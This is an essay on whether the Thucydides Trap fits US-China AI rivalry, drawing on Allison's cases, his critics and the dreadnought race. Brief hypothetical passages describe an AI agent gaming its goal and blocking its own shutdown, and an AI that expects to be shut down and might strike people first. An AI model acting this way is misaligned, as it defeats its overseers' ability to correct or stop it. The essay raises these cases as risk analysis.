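# Advanced AI as a shared hazard and the limits of the Thucydides Trap

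## What is the Thucydides Trap, and what does it claim about rivals?

The Thucydides Trap is the tendency towards war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The novelist Herman Wouk spoke of a "Thucydidean trap" in 1980, but the American political scientist Graham Allison gave the term its present meaning, with China and the United States in mind. The phrase has since entered diplomacy. Harvard Kennedy School reported that Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump in May 2026 whether their countries could overcome the Trap. The same two countries lead the world in artificial intelligence, and much writing about that contest applies Allison's idea. AI makes a state stronger, so each side is alarmed by the other's progress.

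Thucydides, an Athenian historian of the fifth century BCE, wrote about the war between Athens and Sparta. Sparta had been the leading land power of the Peloponnese for a century when Athens grew into a rival within about fifty years. The fighting began with a quarrel between two lesser cities, Corinth and Corcyra, but Thucydides wrote that the rise of Athens and "the fear that this inspired in Sparta" made war inevitable. Sparta won after some thirty years, and the war left both cities in ruins.

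### The sixteen cases

Allison turned that remark into a claim about modern history in *The Thucydides Trap*, a September 2015 article for *The Atlantic*. His team at the Belfer Center, the Harvard research institute he then directed, had searched the past 500 years for rising powers that threatened to displace a ruling one. They found sixteen such rivalries, twelve of which ended in war. His book *Destined for War* followed in 2017. The political scientist Hanania suspects that it became the most influential work of its kind partly because of these numbers, since others had made similar claims without them.

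The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists the rivalries in order of date.

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | War? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No |
| Early 16th century | France | Habsburgs | Yes |
| 16th–17th centuries | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Yes |
| Early 17th century | Habsburgs | Sweden | Yes |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Yes |
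| Late 17th to mid-18th centuries | France | Britain | Yes |
| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Britain | France | Yes |
| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | Yes |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Yes |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | Yes |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | Yes |
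| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Yes |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Yes |
| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No |
| 1990s onwards | Britain and France | Germany | No |

The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes the team's method. The team relied on standard histories to identify the rising and ruling powers, and on *The New Cambridge Modern History* where historians disagreed. It counted as a war any conflict that killed at least 1,000 people a year. Only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet these criteria, so Allison's claim concerns a small class of wars, though that class includes both world wars.

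The peaceful cases had particular causes. Spain and Portugal nearly fought over the lands Columbus had reached, then divided the New World between them in the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas. Neither could easily afford a war, but the Belfer team gives more weight to the pope, who had arbitrated and could excommunicate a disobedient king. Both crowns cared more about their legitimacy than the balance of power.

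### How growth turns into war

The mechanism begins with uneven growth. Measured by purchasing power, China's economy was a tenth the size of America's in 1980 and slightly larger by 2014. America's economy grew too, but the mechanism depends on relative power, a state's strength measured against its rivals', so one side's gain is the other's loss. In *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Allison (2020) recalls asking a Senate committee to picture two children on a seesaw, each as heavy as one country's economy. Once the Chinese child is heavier, the American child's feet leave the ground, even if he has lost no weight.

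The ruling power then becomes afraid, more of what the rival could do than of what it intends. Allison's best example is a memorandum that Eyre Crowe, the British Foreign Office's chief Germany watcher, wrote for his king in 1907. Crowe asked whether Germany's conduct or its capability had soured relations, and concluded that capability was the key. He argued that a Germany richer than Britain would build as large a navy as it could afford, and in Henry Kissinger's paraphrase such a navy would be a threat "regardless of German intentions". The argument is bleak because no German assurance could have answered it, including the kaiser's insistence three years later that he adored England.

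The rising power wants a standing that matches its strength. Its people remember old slights and begin to think that arrangements made when they were weak ought to change. Allison sees this in other rising powers besides China, such as the United States around 1900. It threatened Britain and Germany with war over Venezuela. Then, when Colombia would not lease it the Panama Canal Zone, it sponsored a secession and recognised the new country within hours. Relative power matters here because the rising power wants more influence, which others would have to give up.

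Each side's precautions can then alarm the other. In the 1620s the Habsburg general Wallenstein planned a Baltic fleet that he regarded as purely defensive. Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden told his nobles that a great power was closing in on his coast, and in 1630 he landed an army in Germany. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Allison argues that domestic politics makes the dilemma worse, because ambitious politicians learn never to let a competitor look tougher on national security.

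War between rivals usually needs a trigger, which often comes from a third party. Sparta went to the aid of Corinth, which left Athens little choice but to back Corcyra. In 1914, the trigger was the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. At another time the great powers might have let such a quarrel pass, but each had gathered allies to counterbalance its rival, and abandoning one in a crisis would have shifted the balance again. Both could therefore end up in a war that neither had wanted.

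### Power-transition theory

A. F. K. Organski connected shifting power with war before Allison did, setting out power-transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He pictured the world's states as a pyramid, with a dominant state at the top that had arranged the international order to suit itself. In his theory, major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. Organski's followers put the danger point at 80% of the dominant state's power.

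Allison's Thucydides Trap and Organski's older theory differ more than their common subject suggests. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) compares them in a set of reviews of a critical book by the political scientist Steve Chan, and Jack Levy's review is especially clear on the role of dissatisfaction. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late 1870s without a war between them. Allison has to treat this as an exception, whereas Organski's followers can explain it, because they think the United States was content with the order Britain had made and only wanted a bigger share of it. This gives the older theory a limited advantage, because there is no agreed way to measure dissatisfaction, and without one it is too easy to conclude afterwards that a country that rose peacefully must have been satisfied.

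Organski and Allison also differ over who starts the war. Organski said that the challenger does, before it has caught up. In 1980, after looking at more evidence, he and Jacek Kugler revised the timing to after the challenger overtakes its rival. Levy finds the original version puzzling because a state that grows stronger every year has good reason to wait, whereas the declining state has a reason to strike while it still can. In Allison's account, either side may move first, and a third party may drag both into war. Both theories still depend on the rivals' relative strength.

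### Objections to the list and to the reading of Thucydides

Levy's most damaging point about the case list concerns its most famous entry, the First World War, which Allison treats as a struggle between Britain and a rising Germany. But the naval race between the two was more or less over by 1912, and Berlin was frightened by the growth of Russia. On that view Germany was the frightened party, so the war fits the general idea of fear and shifting power but not Allison's pairing of Britain and Germany. Chan adds that many great-power wars broke out with no power transition in progress. Levy accepts this but reasonably cautions that a cause can matter a great deal without being necessary or sufficient.

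Another worry is that the selection of cases is biased. The Belfer team replies that it avoided the usual problem of a biased sample by trying to gather every case since 1500. A critic could fairly object that the team found its cases in histories, and historians are more likely to describe a rivalry as a contest for supremacy if it ended in war. The team also concedes that there is no agreed measure of national power, so deciding whether a state was "rising" at all takes a good deal of judgement.

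Victor Gao, a professor at Soochow University in China, objects that the wars on the list were all conventional. He told 凤凰网 in *高志凯：满足这两个前提，中美终将迎来“不可避免的和平”* (2026) that applying their lesson to two nuclear powers is a fallacy. The list gives his objection some support, since it includes the Soviet Union and the United States, which were both heavily armed with nuclear weapons and did not fight each other directly.

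Classicists and historians object to how the Trap uses Thucydides. Historian Arthur Waldron's review *There is no Thucydides Trap* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2017) cites the classicists Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian for the view that the Greek text contains no such trap. Misenheimer's *Thucydides’ Other “Traps”* (2019) reads the *History* as a study of leadership and political choice, and Platias and Trigkas, in *Unravelling the Thucydides’ Trap*, blame the catchphrase on misreadings of it. They may well be right about the book, but this is mainly an objection to the label, since rising and ruling powers could tend to fight whether or not Thucydides thought so.

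Allison has said since 2015 that war is not inevitable, and he cites the four peaceful cases as proof. The most common criticism of him, that he thinks war is inevitable, is therefore mistaken. Miles Yu makes this criticism in *The Folly of the Thucydides Trap*, where he calls the idea "deterministic nonsense". Allison says his purpose is to prevent a war, not to predict one. He also says he never meant the sixteen cases for statistical analysis. That is hard to reconcile with the Belfer Center article, in which he judged from the historical record that war between China and the United States was "more likely than not", because the cases cannot supply those odds if they are only illustrations.

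The figure of twelve in sixteen therefore seems to deserve little weight. The mechanism seems to deserve more, because fear of a rival's growing strength is a plausible cause of conflict even if nobody can say how often it has led to war. Allison has largely kept his view. At a World Economic Forum discussion in 2026, he called Xi's question to Trump a proper diagnosis of the problem.

### Where AI comes in

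Allison mentions AI once in the survey of Chinese military modernisation in his 2020 paper, in a list with missiles, drone swarms and anti-satellite weapons. AI has since become much more prominent. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that officials and companies once saw AI mainly as a driver of growth but now increasingly see it as an object of strategic competition, described as a "race".

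The reason is that AI could strengthen a country in several ways at once. Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that control of models, chips and capital is improving both countries' economic performance and their ability to project power abroad, while making other states dependent on them. According to the Chinese version, 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文：AI是“帝国技术”，中美将重演帝国兴衰？* (2026), America has the best chips and models but a strained electricity grid, while China has ample electricity and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. Those chips come from Taiwan, which the two countries might well fight over anyway. AI can therefore speed up the uneven growth, deepen the fear and raise the stakes of the most likely crisis.

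A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that the Trap suits military confrontation between territorial powers but fits AI standards or chip exports badly. This objection seems hasty, because the Belfer team already counts scientific and technical capacity as part of national power, and a technology that both enriches and arms a state would have worried Crowe.

The largest prize in this contest would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. A pocket calculator already beats any accountant at arithmetic, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in the rest of the accountant's job and in almost everyone else's. The New York Times' *The one danger that should unite the US and China* grants that the country whose companies built it first would gain extraordinary economic and military advantages, but still urges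 the two countries to work together.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. For example, an AI agent told to reduce the number of open complaints at a call centre might close them unread. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down an AI system. The call centre would face a small version of this if the agent also managed the staff passwords and a manager trying to switch it off could not log in.

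A shared hazard is a danger that would fall on all states, whichever of them caused it. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, gives the example of a model that makes terrorists' work easier, which would be a threat whether it came from San Francisco or Hangzhou. A misaligned system would be a shared hazard only if it were powerful enough to do harm far beyond its owner's premises. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* also raises the prospect of a powerful misaligned system that threatens humanity at large.

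The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* says that great powers want AI for their own advantage, but no responsible country wants a catastrophe. In its strongest form, the criticism based on this point is that the Trap treats AI as a source of strength, which a state should fear only in its rival's hands. But if nobody can control the most advanced systems, a state should also fear them in its own hands, and building them first would not protect it. Each rival would then have a selfish reason to want neither of them to build such a system, and an account of the rivalry based only on relative power would leave that reason out.

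## Does the Thucydides Trap leave out dangers that both rivals share?

The Thucydides Trap leaves out shared dangers if the term means only Allison's causal model, his account of what drives rivals towards war. His advice on how to avoid war discusses many such dangers, so the criticism is much stronger against the model than against Allison himself.

### Wouk's nuclear trap

The phrase comes from a warning about a shared danger. In *Sadness and Hope*, a lecture at the US Naval War College, Wouk (1980) compared the Soviet Union and the United States with Athens and Sparta, which had beaten Persia together and then fallen out. He said the habits of the quarrelsome Greeks did not suit "these dread times of nuclear menace", yet people still behaved the same way and could find no alternative. He called this a Thucydidean trap and feared it might destroy the world.

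Wouk used the term for two rivals that carry on as before when their weapons threaten them both, whether or not one is rising and the other ruling. The shared danger was therefore part of his definition. Allison's definition, some thirty years later, is about a shift in power instead. Wouk doubted that the danger would make anyone behave better. He put his hope in Isaiah's prophecy that nations would beat their swords into ploughshares and, until then, in the courage of people in uniform.

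### The advice in *Destined for War*

The chapter "Twelve Clues for Peace" in Allison's 2017 book draws lessons from the sixteen cases. Science for Peace's review of the book picks out the eighth clue as the most daring, because it rules out a hot war between nuclear superpowers. Allison's reason is mutual assured destruction, in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. In the podcast interview *Graham Allison on "Destined for War"* (Allison and Stewart, 2017), he compared two such rivals to Siamese twins, since neither can strangle the other, however wicked, without killing himself.

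Allison goes further in his 2020 paper, arguing that even a conventional attack between two powers in that condition becomes almost unthinkable unless national survival is at stake. He cites the United States' refusal to rescue the Hungarians who rose against Soviet domination in 1956, and he sees the same caution in the US response to Russia's annexation of Crimea.

According to a review in Asia Times (2017), the book also lists four "mega threats" that China and the United States would have to face together, and AI is not among them. The first is nuclear war between the two countries. The second, which Allison calls nuclear anarchy, is the spread of nuclear weapons to many more states or to terrorists. The third is terrorism with genetically engineered biological weapons, and the fourth is global warming.

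Global warming could harm both countries without either attacking the other. A nuclear war would ruin both, but someone would have to launch a weapon first, and each side can at least try to deter the other from doing so. Allison did consider a danger that requires no attack. In 2020, he asked whether each country's emissions could make the planet uninhabitable for the citizens of either before the end of the century. That would be a shared hazard, since American emissions warm the United States as well as China. Of everything on Allison's list, global warming is the closest to a misaligned AI system, which could also do harm without anyone having meant to attack.

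Allison even had a name for the relationship that such dangers call for, a "rivalry partnership", in which two states compete ruthlessly in some matters and cooperate intensely in others. He took the idea from the Treaty of Chanyuan, in which the Song dynasty made peace with the Liao, its northern neighbour, in 1005. He offered it only as a question, and he admitted that none of the nine ways out of the Trap he had found so far fully convinced him.

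### The two variables in the model

In Allison's account, shared dangers give leaders reasons to resist the pull towards war but do not affect how strong that pull is. When Devin Stewart of the Carnegie Council asked him about the two variables behind the Trap, he named relative power and fear. Stewart then asked about nuclear weapons and trade, and Allison listed both, along with climate change, among the factors that could help the two countries escape.

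Suppose two pairs of rivals are equally matched in wealth, arms and growth. The first pair competes over steel, and the second over a technology with a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody in both countries. Allison's variables could have the same values for both pairs, so his model would predict the same risk of war. But the second pair has a strong reason to cooperate that the first lacks. It may also have more to fight about, if each side thinks the other is being reckless. The danger of the technology could therefore raise or lower the risk of war even if the balance of power stayed the same.

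The fear in Allison's model doesn't seem to include fear of losing control of AI, though a defender might argue that it does. In the model, governments fear their rival, and more fear makes war more likely. A government that fears losing control of AI is partly afraid of its own laboratories, and more of that fear might make it keener to reach an agreement. A single variable cannot sensibly cover both fears when they may have opposite effects.

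The omission is a problem even for the historical cases. The Belfer Center counts the Cold War among its four peaceful outcomes, and Allison believes that mutual assured destruction did much to keep the peace. If so, a factor outside his two variables helped decide one of his sixteen cases, and it could easily decide the next one, since China and the United States both have nuclear weapons.

### What Allison has written about AI

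In October 2023, Allison and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger warned about the dangers of AI in *The Path to AI Arms Control*. After two years of discussions with technology leaders, they thought AI was likely enough to cause a catastrophe for the United States and the world that governments had to act immediately. They asked whether machines with superhuman abilities would threaten human control of the world, and whether small groups could use AI to make viruses that killed on a scale once possible only for great powers. They wanted restraints in place before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts then expected to happen within five years.

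Kissinger and Allison thought that only China and the United States could train the most advanced models, and that this gave them a brief chance to set limits together. They proposed that Joe Biden and Xi meet privately around the time of a summit in San Francisco that November. Each leader would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting the risks. A group of scientists from both countries would advise them. Later, formal negotiations would aim to create an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

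In the same article, Kissinger and Allison still reasoned largely in terms of relative power. They rejected Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI and the psychologist Gary Marcus's plan for a global controlling body, arguing that each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They added that no great power had ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use against it. This is a serious objection to a ban, but they did not consider whether a technology that its owner cannot control might be an exception.

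Allison's 2024 essay *The National Insecurity of AI* discusses both the Trap and the shared danger. He calls AI the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", and reports that almost all American national security experts agree their country must stay ahead. But the essay opens by warning that AI might let many more people make biological weapons, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, might threaten human survival. Allison had questioned the best-informed people he could find and concluded that nobody knew how likely these outcomes were or what to do about them.

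He also recommends exploring arms control with China, disagreeing with colleagues who considered such talks futile. The Soviet Union and the United States each saw the other as a mortal threat, yet they found what he calls "islands of shared interests". Each would have liked to be the only nuclear power but preferred being one of two to being one of many, so they worked together to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Each also wanted the other to keep firm control of its own arsenal, so the United States had an interest in the Soviet Union having electronic locks like its own.

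However, Allison never asks whether his warning that AGI might threaten everyone's survival weakens his claim that America must lead in AI. His nuclear examples don't answer this question, because they are about weapons that spread to others or that somebody fires without permission. Whoever steals a warhead can still control it, but a misaligned AI system might not obey anyone.

Allison described a different sort of restraint at the Davos meetings in January 2026, as reported in Xu (2026), *Graham Allison Sees 'Mutual Deterrence' Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations*. The United States had raised tariffs on China to 145%, China had tightened its control of rare earths, and the two had then agreed to a truce. Allison called the result mutual deterrence, because each country could now seriously harm the other, and thought this made the relationship more stable. He also said that the only alternative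 to coexistence was "co-destruction". AI does not come up in Xu's report, and the argument would not easily extend to it. Deterrence works by influencing a government's decision about whether to do harm, but a government that loses control of an AI system has not decided to do harm.

### The critics' charge of incompleteness

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the bluntest version of this criticism in their October 2026 paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see three risks in a race to superintelligence. The first is that a country could lose the race. The second is that the race could lead to war, because it would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and would leave each side unsure how the balance of power was shifting. They regard both of these as new versions of old worries. The third risk is loss of control, and they call any analysis that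 ignores it "drastically incomplete".

Rendall and colleagues start from the standard idea in international relations that states live in anarchy because no authority stands above them. Superintelligence might give one state a military lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist it. That state could then put itself above the rest. But if superintelligence escaped human control, the AI might end up on top instead. Rendall and colleagues think that people and AI could even fall into a security dilemma of their own. People would fear that the AI was gaining the upper hand, the AI would expect people to shut it down, and both might have a reason to strike first. Allison's model has two contenders, with other parties as possible triggers, so it leaves out the possibility that both contenders lose to an AI that one of them built.

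Rendall and colleagues are less fair to Allison. Their conclusion presents his line about the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry as part of a narrative that a race to superintelligence is inevitable, then follows it with his assurance that America can compete and win, which comes from an article he had published four years earlier. They do not mention that the 2024 essay warns of a threat to human survival and recommends talks with China. They also need the mechanism Allison describes, because their second risk is largely the old fear of a shifting balance of power, which they think could drive otherwise responsible people to cut corners on safety.

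They also give a reason to think that the missing variable might not matter much for predicting war. In their view, policymakers who have no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. If that is right, the danger would have little effect on how governments behave, because a shared hazard can only restrain a government that believes in it. Allison faced the same problem with climate change, and conceded in 2017 that the American government was divided on the issue.

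The critics' strongest point is that war is not the only disaster to worry about. The last column of the Belfer Center's table records only whether each rivalry ended in war, so the entry for China and the United States would be "No" if they raced peacefully to build an AI system that neither could control.

### Cai's symbiotic rivalry

The Chinese critic Cai Cuihong (2025), a professor at Fudan University, argues in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the Thucydides Trap?") that AI both strengthens and weakens the Trap. Cai first explains how AI strengthens it. Power that once took decades to shift could now shift within a few years. Cold War rivals could count each other's warheads, but neither side can now measure the capabilities of a rival's AI models, so misjudgements become more likely. America fears that it is about to lose its lead, while China fears that export controls will keep it in second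 place permanently. And since civilian AI can become military AI with little change, each side has reason to treat the other's ordinary progress as a threat.

Cai contrasts this with three kinds of mutual dependence, which she calls symbiosis. The first is economic, since no country can run the chip supply chain alone. The second is the community of researchers and programmers who share code across borders. The third is security, where the two countries share a vulnerability that neither can deal with alone. AI-driven disinformation could unsettle politics in both countries, the effects of an attack on a power grid or financial system could spread across borders, and loss of control or superintelligence would threaten the survival of all humanity. She concludes that China and the United States must cooperate on preventing misuse, managing crises and setting rules for military AI, even while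 each guards against the other gaining an edge.

Only part of Cai's discussion of security is about shared hazards. Most of it covers disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, which are mainly things that one state does to another. Two countries that can both be hacked are in a position more like mutual deterrence, and each might still want better hackers than its rival. Loss of control fits her argument far better, because neither side could gain from it, but in that discussion she gives it half a sentence and no evidence. Later in the article, she says that a model out of control would quickly affect the whole technical system and that no country could bear the consequences alone, but she does not show that the damage would spread that far.

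Cai acknowledges that common danger does not automatically produce cooperation. A restriction that one country regards as a precaution may look to the other like a bid for advantage. Her example is American export controls, which led China to speed up its research and so made Washington more anxious. Later she says that safety measures can calm a rivalry, because a country that makes its models more transparent and easier to control gives its rival less cause for panic. These passages seem to conflict, and Cai does not reconcile them. Perhaps the difference is that export controls deny the rival something, while testing one's own models for safety does not. If so, a shared hazard would ease the security dilemma only when governments responded to it with measures that take nothing from the rival.

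Her main example of cooperation is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which China and the United States both signed at a summit on AI safety in Britain. She says they signed because losing control of AI could be a disaster for both, not because they trusted each other again. She may be right about their motives, but signing a declaration requires little of a government, so it is weak evidence that either would give up an advantage for the sake of safety.

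Cai concludes that "symbiotic rivalry" describes great powers in the age of AI better than the Thucydides Trap does. She defines it as fierce competition between states that share an economy, a technical community and dangers, which limit how far they can compete. She presents this as a new paradigm, but it is very close to the rivalry partnership that Allison borrowed from the Song dynasty. It seems newer than it is because she takes the Trap to mean that conflict is inevitable, which Allison denies. Half of her own argument also depends on the Trap being real, because she claims that AI strengthens its mechanism.

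### Whether this amends the Trap or replaces it

The Thucydides Trap leaves out the hazard that both rivals share. If the model is meant to explain what governments do, the variable to add is how seriously they take that hazard. The model also needs another outcome besides war and peace, to cover a catastrophe that happens without a war.

These additions amend the Trap but leave most of it in place. A government that worries about losing control of AI can still fear its rival, and that fear may increase the danger of losing control. If America fears that China is about to overtake it, it may skip safety tests to stay ahead, and China may do the same for fear of falling further behind. If this led to a catastrophe for both countries, the fear that Allison describes would be one of its causes, even if they never fought. Without his model, it would be harder to explain why two governments might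 take such a risk.

The shared danger would replace the Trap only if both governments were convinced that nobody could control superintelligence. They would then have no more reason to race for it than to race to start an epidemic at home. But few people who want their country to lead in AI believe this. They expect to keep control, or think they have a fair chance of doing so, and as long as superintelligence might benefit whoever builds it, a rival's progress towards it will be frightening.

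## Whom did dreadnoughts endanger, and whom would advanced AI endanger?

Dreadnoughts, the battleships that Britain and Germany raced to build before the First World War, mainly endangered their owners' enemies. Much of what people fear from AI would also hurt one side more than the other. But if a very capable AI system escaped human control, the country that built it would be in as much danger as its rivals. *A Race to Extinction*, in Harvard International Review, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying that AI poses risks to the winners of a race as well as to the losers. That is true of only some AI dangers, so whether the comparison with battleships holds depends on the danger in question.

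### The naval race from 1906 to 1914

Germany began to build a large battle fleet under laws of 1898 and 1900. Britain had the world's strongest navy, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the German programme, wanted two large warships for every three British ones, according to Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015). He thought that such a fleet would stand a fair chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, so Britain would have to accept Germany as an equal. *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (Seligmann, 2016) explains that Britain would need at least 90 battleships to be sure of defeating 60 German ones, and Tirpitz believed it could neither pay for 90 nor find the crews. The fleet was useful to him only if it endangered Britain, since Britain would hardly have made concessions to a harmless one.

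Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in February 1906. It displaced nearly 18,000 tons, carried ten 12-inch guns and reached 21 knots, while the best battleships of two years earlier displaced about 12,000 tons, carried four 12-inch guns and reached 18 knots (Brose 2014, *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*). Later battleships of the type were called dreadnoughts. Britain also built battle cruisers, which had similar guns but less armour and could exceed 25 knots. Germany had to follow or let its fleet fall out of date, and a 1908 law raised its building rate to four capital ships (dreadnoughts and battle cruisers) a year.

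In March 1909 the British government admitted that it no longer knew how fast Germany was building dreadnoughts. Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy), told Parliament that he had expected Germany to have nine by early 1911, but now thought it might have 13 that year and 17 by the spring of 1912 (Hansard, 1909). Germany had 14 slips large enough to build a dreadnought and three more under construction, up from almost none two years earlier. McKenna asked for four ships and for the power to order parts for another four, which would give Britain 20 against Germany's possible 17.

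McKenna confirmed the four extra ships that July. According to Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, he told Parliament that Britain had already tried restraint, laying down eight large armoured ships in three years while Germany laid down eleven. But the alarm seems to have been exaggerated. McKenna had expected the ships of Germany's 1908 programme to be ready in the autumn of 1910. Hansard (1910) gives June 1911 as the earliest official German completion date for ships of the 1908 and 1909 programmes. Britain had committed itself to building all eight of its own ships by the time Parliament heard those dates.

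Britain and Germany talked about naval limits for several years without success. According to Brose, Germany offered in 1909 to slow its shipbuilding if Britain first promised to stay neutral in any war on the continent. Britain wanted the slowdown first and would not make a promise that might let Germany defeat France and Russia. Britain's war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912 and came back without an agreement. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because Tirpitz could block any deal and Britain wanted one mainly to keep its naval superiority at a lower price.

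Winston Churchill, who had succeeded McKenna, then proposed a "naval holiday" in which neither country would start new capital ships for a year. He made the offer publicly three times in 1912 and 1913, and Berlin regarded it as an attempt to cripple the German fleet (Maurer 2014). The suspicion was understandable, since a pause would have left Britain's lead in place. The two sides had little to bargain over except their relative strength and the money they were spending on it.

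Germany fell behind because it lacked money. It had to put its army first, and its shipbuilding budget fell by 15% after 1911. By 1913 Britain was spending £48.8 million a year on its navy, about twice as much as Germany. Hugh Watson, the British naval attaché in Berlin, whose reports Seligmann (2024) edited, thought Britain's evident resolve had weakened Tirpitz and his allies after the German navy law of 1912. By the outbreak of war in 1914, Britain had comfortably won the naval race. Bönker counts 45 British capital ships built or under construction at that point, against 26 German ones. Brose's figures come to 37 against 26, probably because he leaves out some ships still under construction.

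Some historians doubt that Germany was the main reason for Britain's naval shipbuilding and think the Admiralty worried more about France and Russia. Seligmann finds this hard to believe, because Japan had destroyed Russia's navy by 1905 and Britain placed its dreadnoughts facing Germany. Bönker takes the middle view that German shipbuilding became the main influence on British plans only after 1906. The disagreement matters little here, because both sides agree that Britain built its ships to fight other navies.

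### The harm that dreadnoughts did to their owners

Dreadnoughts did hurt the countries that built them, most obviously through their cost. The British navy estimates rose from £35.1 million in 1909 to £40.6 million a year later, a total that McKenna himself called "gigantic" in Hansard (1910). The government raised new taxes to pay for the ships, even though this led to a constitutional crisis. Germany borrowed half the cost of its dreadnoughts, and its treasury secretary resigned in 1912 rather than accept another increase. HMS Dreadnought also reduced the value of every older battleship, and Britain had the most of these, with 39 built or under construction in 1904 against Germany's 24. McKenna insisted that the old ships were not obsolete but admitted that their useful lives were now shorter.

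These costs were heavy, but the governments chose to pay them and could have stopped. Churchill calculated in 1913 that if Britain dropped four ships and Germany two, Britain would save £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. The expense was a cost of having the ships, not a danger that the ships themselves posed.

Accidental explosions are a better candidate. On 9 July 1917, the dreadnought HMS Vanguard blew up at anchor in Scapa Flow, the fleet's base in Orkney. Schleihauf concludes in *Disaster in Harbour* that the most likely cause was an accident with cordite, the propellant for the ship's guns, and finds no evidence for the rumours of sabotage. He puts the death toll at 804, while the Royal Navy (2017) says 843 of the 845 crew died and calls the explosion its worst wartime accident. Internal explosions also destroyed four other British ships during the war, but none was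 a dreadnought.

The explosion did little damage beyond the ship. Vanguard's main guns needed about 110 tons of cordite in peacetime, and British battleships carried more in wartime, yet the most significant piece of wreckage to reach another ship was a metal plate about six feet long, which landed on the deck of HMS Bellerophon. Some of the dead were not members of the crew, including a Japanese naval observer and two Australian sailors held in the cells, but all of them were on board. The explosion also destroyed the ship that had caused it, so Vanguard could do no further harm to the fleet. When the navy tightened its rules for handling cordite, its ships had no ability to resist.

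The First World War is the hardest event to reconcile with the claim that dreadnoughts endangered only adversaries. It caused nearly 40 million casualties, many of them from countries that took no part in the naval race. Bönker does not think the race caused the decision for war in 1914, but he believes it created distrust and made German leaders panic about losing their place as a world power. Brose gives the race a larger role in spreading the war. He thinks fear of German sea power helped bring Britain in, and that Britain helped push Turkey towards Germany by seizing two dreadnoughts its shipyards had just built for Turkey.

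So the rivalry did endanger bystanders. Germany invaded Belgium, which had no dreadnoughts. But governments ordered the war, and the ships operated only under orders. The danger also didn't reach every state. Spain and Sweden, for example, stayed out of the war. The claim therefore describes the dreadnoughts reasonably well but understates the danger of the race.

### Which AI dangers would all states share?

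AI dangers can be sorted by who would be hurt and whether it would matter who had built the system.

| Danger | Who would be hurt | Would it matter who built the system? | Shared hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use by a rival | The rival's target | Yes | No |
| Misuse by a third party | The chosen victims, or everyone if the harm spreads | Only a little | Sometimes |
| Accidental escalation | Both rivals, and perhaps their neighbours | Only a little, since either side could set it off | Between the rivals |
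| Local accident | The system's owner, its users and people nearby | Yes | No |
| Loss of control of a very capable system | Everyone | Not for the harm, though perhaps for the likelihood | Yes |

Deliberate use of AI by a rival is the danger most like the one dreadnoughts posed. Rendall and colleagues report a worry that AI could find and destroy a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. Either would cancel the other side's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent even a superintelligence from doing this. If he is wrong, the owner of such a system would be safer and its rival much less safe, which is roughly what Tirpitz wanted from his fleet.

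Misuse by a third party, such as the terrorists in Singer's example, could fall into either category, depending on what they did with the model. A contagious virus could spread to every country, while a gang that used AI to empty bank accounts in Canada would mainly harm Canadians. Who built the model matters a little, because the builder decides what safeguards it has. The naval race had no equivalent, since a terrorist group could hardly have stolen a dreadnought and crewed it, which took 800 people.

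Accidental escalation happens when a war starts or grows because somebody misreads events. Rendall and colleagues think AI could make this more likely by giving leaders less time to decide and flooding them with machine-generated information during a crisis. A cyberattack could also disable one side's forces without its knowledge, and both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

The Vanguard explosion shows how easily people can mistake an accident for an attack. Within about ten minutes the fleet received orders to defend the anchorage against submarines, and it did not stand down until the next morning. Britain was already at war with Germany, so the mistake did not start a war. But if an AI system running a country's electricity grid failed during a crisis over Taiwan, the government might conclude that its rival had sabotaged the grid, and retaliate. Both countries would suffer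 in the resulting war, whichever had made the mistake, while a country outside the quarrel might escape harm, at least if the war stayed conventional.

A local accident hurts the people near it. Harvard International Review describes an AI trained to pick strawberries that instead learns to pick the nearest red object. In another field, it also picks red peppers. The farmer loses some peppers, but a pepper grower in another country loses nothing and might even sell more.

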